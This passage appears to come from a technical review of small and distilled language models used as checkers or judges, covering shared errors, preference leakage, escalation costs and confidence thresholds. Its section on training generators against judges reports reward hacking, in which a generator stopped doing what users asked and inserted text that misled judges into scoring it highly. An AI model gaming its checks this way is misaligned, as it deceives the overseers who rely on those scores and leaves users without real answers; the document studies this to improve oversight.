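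Periodic relabelling, where people label recent cases and the trainer updates the checker, makes sense but has little direct evidence to support it. None of these studies follows a checker through months of use. The closest result, from Singh and colleagues, concerns answers from stronger generators rather than new tasks. Retraining their judges from scratch on the newer answers raised accuracy on new mathematics questions by 4 to 7 points. Continuing to train the old judges on those answers took fewer steps but raised accuracy by only 0 to 3 points.

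## Checking stronger models and models trained against the checker

Replacing the generator also changes the checker's task, because the new generator may be stronger than the checker or make different mistakes from the model whose answers the checker trained on. The hardest case is when a developer uses the checker's verdicts as a reward, because training then pushes the generator towards answers the checker accepts, whether or not they are correct.

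### Is checking easier than solving?

A weak model can check a strong one only if checking takes less skill than solving, as it clearly does for some problems. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trial division means trying 22 smaller primes before reaching 83, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factoring as an example of this asymmetry and argues that always using the largest available model as the checker may waste computation.

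The shoes problem has no such shortcut, because a checker has to redo the step the generator got wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to write their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging. On harder problems, the checker's own solution is wrong more often, which leads it to reject correct answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of these false alarms contained a mistake in the checker's own solution.

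A checker that solves the whole problem again therefore gets little benefit from the asymmetry. Subquestions might recover some of it, since asking whether a solution gives the number of pairs takes less work than finding the total. The checkers in this study only wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict, so the study did not test whether subquestions help.

### Stronger generators make errors that look right

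Zhou and colleagues used each of 15 models as both generator and checker. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. None had special training as a checker. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on academic and professional knowledge, and 901 that require reasoning about a text. They called a problem hard if few of the models' attempts at it succeeded.

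Problem difficulty mainly affected how often checkers accepted right answers, while generator strength mainly affected how often they caught wrong ones. In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the drop doesn't come from the stronger generator failing on different problems.

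Weak generators often write solutions that contradict themselves. One might write that John buys six pairs and then multiply 60 by twelve, and a checker can notice that contradiction without understanding the problem. The wrong solution that counts twelve shoes has no such contradiction, because every line follows from the first mistake. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to look for surface errors in the generators' solutions, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

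Suppose the weak generator is right 50% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers from both (these three figures are invented). At the measured catch rates, checking would cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 25% for the weak generator, but only from 10% to 9% for the strong one.

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so shared blind spots may partly explain why the 17% is so low. But the general pattern held for nearly all the checkers, and again when Zhou and colleagues tried reasoning models and a checker with 235 billion parameters.

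On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems were also better checkers, with a correlation above 0.9. But on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, however well the checker solved problems. A checker's strength matters less when it doesn't have to solve the problem, as when Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the reference answer.

Zhou and colleagues also compared a small checker, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o. Each generator wrote 64 answers per problem, the checker discarded those it judged wrong, and the researchers measured the share of correct answers among the rest. The small checker came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on answers from strong generators. But in those cases neither checker raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points. A tester who compares a student with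 its teacher only on a strong generator's answers could find them equally good because both miss most of the errors.

Pairing a weak generator with a strong checker works better. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma 2 9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma 2 27B, and was 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Across all the problems in a subject, filtering usually closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator.

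These checkers had not trained on any generator's answers. For a checker that has, those answers may become out of date. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from generators that solved 17 to 26% of a set of competition problems, then tested them on answers from newer generators that solved 42 to 50%. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the newer answers in all nine combinations of base model and training method. Judges trained on the newer answers generalized better to the older ones, scoring between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above the judges trained on those. If a trainer has to choose, it is therefore safer to use answers from the strongest available generator.

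These losses are much smaller than the fall from 68% to 17%. Singh and colleagues' judges saw a right and a wrong answer side by side, and an error that looks convincing on its own may stand out next to a correct solution. The Askers in ART were trained on LLaMA 70B's answers but still helped ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### When the checker shares the generator's mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, a wrong answer gets past both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same answers, it gets past both 20% of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, when each checker misses a share $m$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

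$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 12%. However, independent checkers also reject more right answers. If each checker rejects 10% of right answers, two independent checkers together reject 19%, while two identical ones reject 10%.

Distillation makes models likely to miss the same errors. If a teacher accepts the wrong answer 720, its student will probably accept it too, and a generator trained on the same teacher's solutions will tend to write it. Asking the teacher to check the answer too won't expose the mistake.

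To measure how alike two models' mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduce a score called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It has the same form as Cohen's kappa. For each multiple-choice question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has $n$ options, it is

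$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{n-1}$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option.

Two fully confident models that each get 80% of four-option questions right have a $c_{\text{exp}}$ of 0.653. If they always give the same wrong answers, CAPA is 1. If they fail on the same questions but choose different wrong options, it is 0.42. Error consistency, an older measure, would count both cases as perfect similarity. If they never fail on the same question, CAPA is −0.15.

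Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others to 8,707 exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

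Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it needn't involve favouritism. A judge without an answer key accepts answers that agree with its own, including any mistake it would have made itself. The study is also correlational, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

Choosing a checker from another developer can reduce shared mistakes, but this may help less as models improve. Across 130 models on two benchmarks, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result doesn't directly cover today's strongest ones.

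A related problem affects how people test models trained on a teacher's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed that a judge can overrate a student because the judge is related to the student's teacher. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a copy of a small model on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the copies against each other. Their leakage score for two teachers $i$ and $j$ is

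$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when $j$ is the judge. If each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time, $W_{ii}$ is 60%, $W_{ij}$ is 40% and the score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the original judges, closer relations produced larger scores:

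| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

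The score depends heavily on which two teachers are paired. It was −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama but 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and the pattern was the same with a larger student. All the large scores involve Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama write so similarly that each rates the other's student about as highly as its own.

Much of the bias concerns style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematics questions showed the least leakage and subjective ones showed more, so leakage is of little concern to a tester who only counts right and wrong verdicts against a key. It matters more when the teacher rates a student checker's written reasoning, especially as the smallest students in the study showed the most leakage. Telling a judge about the problem isn't a reliable fix. In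 a separate test against human labels, the bias was 17.8 points without such a prompt and 18.3 with it. Calibrating the judge's scores on separate examples cut it to 7.3.

### Training a generator to please the checker

A weaker model's judgements can improve a stronger model. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion that had been fine-tuned for each task. Across 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, exceeding the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains tended to be larger where the two models had made different mistakes. However, the labels were fixed, so the larger models couldn't get better ones by changing their answers.

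In reinforcement learning, a generator trained against a checker may find answers that score highly without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this on ordinary user requests, which have no answer key. A large judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned from about 164,000 examples scored this way. They then supplied the reward for training three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the large judge graded the generators' answers to 1,000 new requests.

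Some of the small judges learned to write only the score. The others first learned to reproduce the large judge's reasoning as well as its score, and then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the large judge's score and $\hat{s}$ the small judge's. A judge that writes 4 when the large judge gave 7 gets 0.89, and one that writes no valid score gets −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly, which they had failed to do 5 to 10% of the time.

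The table gives each small judge's agreement with the large judge on a fixed test, corrected for chance and multiplied by 100. It also gives the large judge's evaluation of the generators at the end of training.

| Small judge | Agreement | Generators at the end, according to the large judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14B, score only, with criteria written by the large judge | 89.7 | Poor |
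| 4B, learned the large judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very good |
| 8B, learned the large judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very good |
| 4B, reasons, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Poor |
| 8B, reasons, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Poor |

A judge's agreement on a fixed test was almost useless for predicting whether training against it would lead to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the 4B judge that had learned the teacher's reasoning did not appear to, despite scoring nearly 4 points lower. Almost all the generators ended with nearly the top mark from the judge that trained them. Using a larger score-only judge delayed the fall in the large judge's marks but did not prevent it.

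Longer reasoning also seemed to help. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges on shorter versions of the large judge's reasoning, and the judge that wrote about 43 tokens led to worse hacking than the one that wrote about 200. The judge that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens gave the best results.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama generator trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. In all of the more than 100 answers they inspected, it used the same strategy of including text that misled judges into treating this failure as correct. The large judge kept giving these answers high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy. GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, was also misled. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, it gave this 8-billion-parameter generator 89.6%, above Gemini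 2.5 and just below o3, then one of OpenAI's best models.

So the generators trained with reasoning judges had also hacked the reward, by exploiting a weakness that the large judge shared. This is probably because the small judges had learned the large judge's way of reasoning, including its blind spots. Generators trained with judges that reasoned but had never seen the large judge's reasoning learned tricks that fooled only those judges. Liu and colleagues conclude from this comparison that access to the large judge's reasoning makes a small judge more effective, which is true by the measure they set out to improve. For someone who wants good answers, the comparison is closer to a warning, because using the large judge to test generators trained with a small judge distilled from it can hide reward hacking.

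Only the Llama generator did so well on the public benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting model. The trick appeared only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, when the large judge's marks jumped after rising slowly, so a shorter run would have looked like modest but real progress.

### Several narrow judges in place of one

Other researchers report better results with even smaller judges. In *TinyJudge*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distil judgement into several specialist models with 0.6 billion parameters each and use them together as the reward. This reward trains a model to follow constraints that a program can't verify, such as a request for a friendly tone. They report that total training time fell to a third, and they describe the method as robust.

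The task and the design both differ from those in Liu and colleagues' study. A judge that gives one score for a whole answer can reward text unrelated to the request. A specialist checks only one kind of constraint, which is easier to learn, and a misleading passage has to mislead several models at once. This protection is weaker if the specialists learned from the same teacher and miss the same errors it does. An answer can also satisfy every constraint and still be false. A fair comparison of the two designs would require training the same generator with each for the same number of steps and having people read its answers.

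*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another small judge that worked. The judge uses a small classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to decide whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. A generator trained with this judge did better than one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts. The generator trained with the small judge also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, so the gain wasn't only in a judge's scores.

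This seems to conflict with the failure of Liu and colleagues' score-only judges, one of which also had a list of criteria. But that judge combined the criteria into a single score, while the 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored each one separately. Science questions may also leave less room for empty but persuasive text than open-ended requests do. The paper covers only one family of generators and one training set-up, and presents its checks against reward hacking as specific to that setting.

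The same design can reward a model for asking good questions. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to verify claims by breaking them into questions, and normally uses a 32-billion-parameter judge for five of its seven rewards. In one experiment, eight small classifiers that share a model of about 400 million parameters replace this judge. They learned from its earlier verdicts about, for example, whether a question can be answered and whether the questions cover the whole claim. Training all eight took about 24 hours on one H100 graphics card. The classifiers then stay fixed while the question-asking model trains. One of them supplies two of the rewards, so any mistake it learned affects both.

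A fixed judge gives the generator a fixed target. In *J-Zero* (2026), one model writes problems, another answers them and a third judges the answers. Updating the judge during training raised the answering model's overall benchmark score from 35.8 to 37.5 with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and from 34.5 to 37.6 with an 8-billion-parameter one. With updates, the answering model scored almost as high with the small judge as with the large one. These scores don't show whether the updates prevented reward hacking or improved training in some other way.

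Developers still choose judges largely by fixed tests. For *Apertus 1.5*, an open model released in October 2026, the developers chose Qwen3.6-27B to pick preferred answers during training because of its accuracy and cost. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B matched or beat a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three judging benchmarks, scoring 84.0% against 77.5% on JudgeBench. Newer small models can evidently do as well as older large ones on such tests. But the judges that Liu and colleagues trained also looked nearly equal on a fixed test, and the differences appeared only after hundreds of training steps. A long trial run, with people reading a sample of the answers, would be a better basis for the choice.

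## What a small checker saves and when to escalate

Before a small checker can be used, its developers have to buy the teacher's output, train the student, and collect correctly labelled cases to test it on. Once it is in use, they pay for hosting and for each check, and someone bears the loss from every wrong answer it accepts. The teacher's output can be a small part of the total. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, estimate that 20,000 verdicts from GPT-4 cost $364, less than two cents each. The subquestions that Tarasov and Shridhar collected cost about $100. Paying people to label test cases probably costs more, and a checker that is prompted but not trained needs those labels too.

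### The price of a check

A small checker can decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger model or a person, which is called escalation. Let $c_s$ be the cost of a small check, $c_l$ the cost of a large one, and $e$ the share of cases that the small checker escalates. Every case needs a small check and a share $e$ also needs a large one, so the average cost is

$$C = c_s + e\,c_l$$

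Sending every case to the large checker would cost $c_l$. The difference is the saving per check, and a set-up cost $F$ is recovered after $N$ checks, where

$$N = \frac{F}{(1-e)\,c_l - c_s}$$

With invented values of $c_s$ = \$0.0002, $c_l$ = \$0.01 and $e$ = 0.2, the average check costs \$0.0022 and saves \$0.0078. The savings cover a set-up cost of \$2,000 after about 256,000 checks. Doubling $c_s$ raises that number to 263,000, while doubling $e$ raises it to 345,000. When the small checker is this cheap, reducing how often it escalates is more useful than reducing its cost further.

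The figure of \$0.0002 a check assumes that the small checker is in constant use. If a graphics card rents for \$1 an hour (also an invented figure), it has to run 5,000 checks an hour, day and night, to reach that cost. The rent is about \$730 a month however little the card is used. At 50,000 checks a month, each check costs \$0.0146, which is more than a check by the large checker.

A small model can also lose its price advantage by writing too much. This table lists the prices that *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) used in spring 2026. The last column applies them to a check that reads 800 tokens and writes 300.

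| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.0069 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.0065 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.0023 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $0.0020 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $0.0005 |

Both developers have released newer models since, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. GPT-5.4 mini writing about 1,300 tokens of reasoning costs as much as GPT-5.4 writing 300. GPT-5.4 nano reaches the same cost at about 5,000 tokens. Repeated checks also reduce the savings. The 9-billion-parameter student in *Generative Verifiers* wrote 32 checks of each solution, which takes roughly as much computation as one check of the same length by a 288-billion-parameter model.

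### What escalation does to accuracy

If the small checker is right on a share $A_k$ of the cases it keeps, and the large checker is right on a share $A_l$ of the cases it receives, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$A = (1-e)\,A_k + e\,A_l$$

Let $A_s$ be the small checker's accuracy on the cases it escalates. The gain over using the small checker alone is then

$$e\,(A_l - A_s)$$

Escalation therefore helps only where the large checker does better than the small one on the escalated cases. It can't correct errors the small checker is confident about, because those cases are never escalated.

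Suppose the small checker is right 85% of the time and escalates 20% of cases, and the large checker is right on 95% of those. If the small checker tends to have low confidence when it is wrong, it might be right on 92% of the cases it keeps and only 57% of those it escalates, which gives the system an accuracy of 92.6%. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the system's accuracy is 87%. If it is confident in all its errors, it escalates only cases it had already judged correctly, and the system's accuracy falls to 84%, below the 85% the small checker achieves alone.

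A small model's confidence can be a poor guide to which verdicts to escalate. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) prompted three models to choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with people's. They measured how often a verdict that agreed with people came with higher confidence than one that didn't, where 50% means that confidence is uninformative. When confidence was the probability the model gave to its own verdict, the figure was 64% for GPT-4 Turbo, 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 46% for Mistral 7B, so escalating Mistral's least confident verdicts would have been slightly worse than escalating at random.

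### Programs as the first checker

PAJAMA, a system that Huang, Qiu and Sala describe in the same paper, uses programs as its cheap first checker. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short Python programs for each dataset. Each program scores an answer on one of ten criteria, such as readability, relevance or logical structure. The researchers kept the 8 to 21 programs that did best on up to 500 labelled examples. These programs vote on which of two answers is better, and a statistical model weights the votes to estimate the probability that each is better. If the probabilities are close to one half, PAJAMA escalates the pair to a language model.

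On their own, the programs agreed with the reference labels on 78.1% of pairs from five datasets and ran 47 times faster than OLMo 2 13B, which agreed on 79.7%. However, GPT-4 supplied the labels for more than half of those pairs. The criteria are also better suited to judging general writing quality than correctness. A program that measures readability would give about the same score to the solutions that reach 720 and 360. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may fail on complex reasoning.

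Their results with different language models behind the programs show that the effect of escalation depends on the second checker. The table gives accuracy by the share of pairs escalated.

| Second checker | 3% | 13% | 32% | 42% | 61% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 77.4 | 76.5 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 53.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 77.7 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 87.7 |

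The 1B model barely beats guessing, so escalating pairs to it lowers accuracy. The 7B model is 3 points less accurate than the programs overall, but escalating a third of the pairs to it adds 1.9 points. The formula for the gain implies that it is about 6 points more accurate than the programs on the pairs they are least sure of. With the 14B model, accuracy keeps rising as more pairs are escalated, so the right share depends on the budget. When 32% of pairs are escalated, the combined system runs about three times as fast as the 14B model alone and is 4 points less accurate.

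The programs' own votes were a good guide to which pairs to escalate. Huang and colleagues also trained a separate model to choose the pairs. With 2,170 labelled examples, it hardly beat random selection, and it needed about 79,000 to match the votes.

The programs can also label training data in place of the teacher, for about $7 instead of $364. Small models trained on the programs' labels scored 55.8% and 61.6% on RewardBench, a test of choosing between two answers, compared with 52.2% and 57.5% for those trained on GPT-4's labels. But guessing would give about 50%, so neither set of labels produced a good checker.

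### When repeated scoring beats escalation

Lail and Markham compared escalation with simpler ways of improving a prompted judge. The judge scored each of four answers from 1 to 10 and was counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than all the others. One method averaged eight scores per answer. Another added a sentence to the prompt about what matters in that kind of task, such as valid steps and an accurate final answer in mathematics. The costs are relative to a single score per answer from GPT-5.4.

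| Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, task criteria | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores, task criteria | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores, task criteria | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, extra GPT-5.4 scores where mini's scores vary | 74.9% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
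| GPT-5.4, eight scores, task criteria | 83.6% | 5.3 |

Escalation cost more than the best cheap methods and was less accurate, although this result comes from only about 340 test examples. One reason is that the spread of the mini model's scores barely predicted its mistakes. A wrong judgement had a wider spread than a correct one only 60% of the time. Escalating also had little room to improve accuracy, since the large model with eight scores was just 2.3 points more accurate than the mini model. Replacing the scores of only some of the four answers rarely changed which one ranked first.

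These results are consistent with PAJAMA's. The first checker here, eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini, cost more than one score from GPT-5.4, whereas PAJAMA's programs cost almost nothing to run. Escalation helps most when the second checker is much more expensive and much more accurate than the first.

Averaging may also help less when a checker has to accept or reject a single answer. Lail and Markham counted ties as errors, and averaging eight scores instead of using one cut GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% to 4.5% of examples. Much of the 9.8-point gain therefore probably came from breaking ties, which don't occur when a checker judges only one answer.

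### Thresholds with a guarantee

Anyone who uses escalation has to decide how confident the small checker must be to keep a case. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold $\lambda$ so that

$$P\big(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the disagreement rate that the user will tolerate. The guarantee itself holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and they set $\delta$ to 0.1.

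The method needs a few hundred cases that people have labelled; the main tests used 500. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in small steps. At each step, it calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given the cases above the threshold, and it stops before that upper limit exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the checker disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 cases above the threshold. The observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold can go lower. With 18 disagreements, the observed rate of 9% is still below $\alpha$, but the upper limit is about 12.2%, so the threshold is too low.

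This margin matters in practice. Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of a chatbot dataset with a target of 85% agreement. Their system, which tried Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 Turbo, met the target in 91% of the splits. GPT-4 Turbo alone, with a threshold chosen from the observed rate and no margin, met it in 54%.

Averaging a model's probabilities over up to five prompts, each with different examples of people's preferences, can give better confidence estimates. When a Mistral 7B verdict that agreed with people was compared with one that didn't, the agreeing one had the higher confidence 63% of the time, up from 46% without averaging. Using one prompt per model instead of five cut the system's cost from 2.8 to 0.66 times that of prompting GPT-4 once per case, and the share of cases it decided fell from 63.2% to 60.9%.

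Cases that no model decides still need a verdict. At a target of 80% agreement, the system cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4 but left 22% of cases undecided. If a person reviewed those cases at a hypothetical 50 cents each, the reviews would add 11 cents to the average cost per case, far more than any of the model checks.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the checker will meet, and that disagreement rises more or less steadily as the threshold falls. The guarantee covers only the cases the system decides, and only on average. Jung and colleagues tested a departure from the first assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The system still met its targets more than 90% of the time, but training a generator against the checker would be a bigger change.

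Agreement can also be the wrong thing to guarantee when the checker judges answers as right or wrong, because a checker that accepts every answer may already meet the target. It would be better to apply the same procedure to the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and to set the target well below the generator's own error rate.

### Distilling a panel of checkers

Developers can train a small checker on the combined judgement of many checkers instead of backing it up with a large one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 open models with up to 72 billion parameters scored every answer.

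Some of these checkers are much better than others, so Weaver has to estimate how far to trust each one. It does this almost without labels, from how often the checkers agree. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are right, $a_i$ the probability that checker $i$ accepts a right answer, and $b_i$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If two checkers make their mistakes independently,

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = \pi\,a_i a_j + (1-\pi)\,b_i b_j$$

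We can count the left side without knowing which answers are right, and we can estimate $\pi$ by labeling about 1% of the questions. The 33 checkers form 528 pairs, which is plenty to estimate 66 unknown probabilities. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because models tend to share mistakes. If several checkers accept 720 for the same reason, Weaver will tend to treat their agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

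Even so, Weaver chose well. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and general exam questions.

| How the final answer is chosen | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver's choice among 100 answers | 87.7% |
| A perfect checker's choice among 100 answers | 91.9% |

Running 33 checkers on 100 answers takes a great deal of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance, or 98.7% by another figure in the same paper. The computation for checking fell by 99.97%. The total computation, including writing the 100 answers, fell by about 97%. Checking with the small model added 0.57% to the computation used to write the answers.

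These savings are relative to a panel that few people would run. The developers also have to run the panel once to produce the training scores. They trained and tested the small scorer on an 80:20 split of the same benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the scorer would work on a new task.

### Buying more answers instead

Weaver's results suggest that paying for more answers from the generator would not replace a checker. Without a checker, taking a majority vote over 100 answers added only 3.8 points to Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, and the benefit levelled off after the first few answers. Voting raised the weaker Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 47.2% to 57.2%, while Weaver with checkers of up to 8 billion parameters raised it to 70.0%.

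Generating a few extra answers and taking a vote can still be worth the cost, because voting doesn't require training or testing a checker. Voting among three answers helped GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. But voting only works if the answers are short enough to compare, and using three answers triples the cost of generation. If each answer costs \$0.01, two more cost \$0.02, about nine times as much as the \$0.0022 check with escalation. If a trained scorer is already available, it works best combined with extra answers, which help much more when the scorer can pick out the right one.

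### Prompting a cheap model instead

Distillation is harder to justify when the alternative is a cheap current model, because that model has almost no set-up cost. At spring 2026 prices, GPT-5.4 nano does a short check for about \$0.0005. A distilled checker at \$0.0002 would save about \$0.0003 per check, so it would take about 6 million checks to recover a set-up cost of \$2,000, compared with 256,000 when the alternative is a large model. This assumes that both small checkers are equally accurate and escalate equally often. Distillation therefore usually has to produce better verdicts than the cheap model to be worth its set-up cost.

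Training can make those verdicts much better, as it did for ThinknCheck. But a fair comparison should give the prompted model its best set-up as well. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash better at telling successful from failed attempts at computer tasks, without any training. Their main change was to average all the scores the model might give on a 20-point scale, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 15 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.4, the averaged score is 13, whereas an ordinary judge would write 15.

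Making the scale finer raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5% at almost no extra cost, though the provider has to reveal the probabilities. Checking three criteria separately and combining them gave 78.3%, while the best single criterion gave 76.4%. Repeating each check 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%, a small gain for 16 times the computation. Neither Kwok and colleagues nor Lail and Markham compared this set-up with a distilled student.

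### Which to choose

At a few thousand checks a month, prompting is the obvious choice, with task criteria in the prompt and perhaps three scores per answer. Lail and Markham found that three scores gave most of the benefit of eight. A distilled checker becomes worthwhile at hundreds of thousands of checks if the alternative is a large model, and at millions if the alternative is a cheap model that is nearly as accurate.

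A small checker has to recover its training cost before the task changes. If a new generator or grading standard forces the developers to retrain every three months at the full \$2,000, they need about 2,800 checks a day to break even against the large model in the invented example. Changing a prompt is much easier than retraining. PAJAMA's programs were also easy to adapt, losing only 1.6 points on average when Huang and colleagues moved them to another dataset and used new labels to reset their thresholds and weights.

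Privacy can justify a small checker at any volume, because an organisation can run it on its own machines. Escalating to an outside provider gives up part of that benefit, since the provider would still see one case in five in the example. To keep all the data in-house, the organisation would have to send doubtful cases to staff or to a larger open model that it hosts itself. Buying verdicts on private data from an outside teacher model raises the same problem during training.

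The cost of false passes can outweigh these savings. The invented system saves \$7.80 per 1,000 checks over using the large checker every time. If it lets through one more wrong answer per 1,000 than the large checker, it is worth using only if a false pass costs less than \$7.80. With ten more, the limit is 78 cents. A false pass may cost less than that when filtering training data, but a wrong total on a customer's bill could easily cost more, which would make the large checker cheaper.
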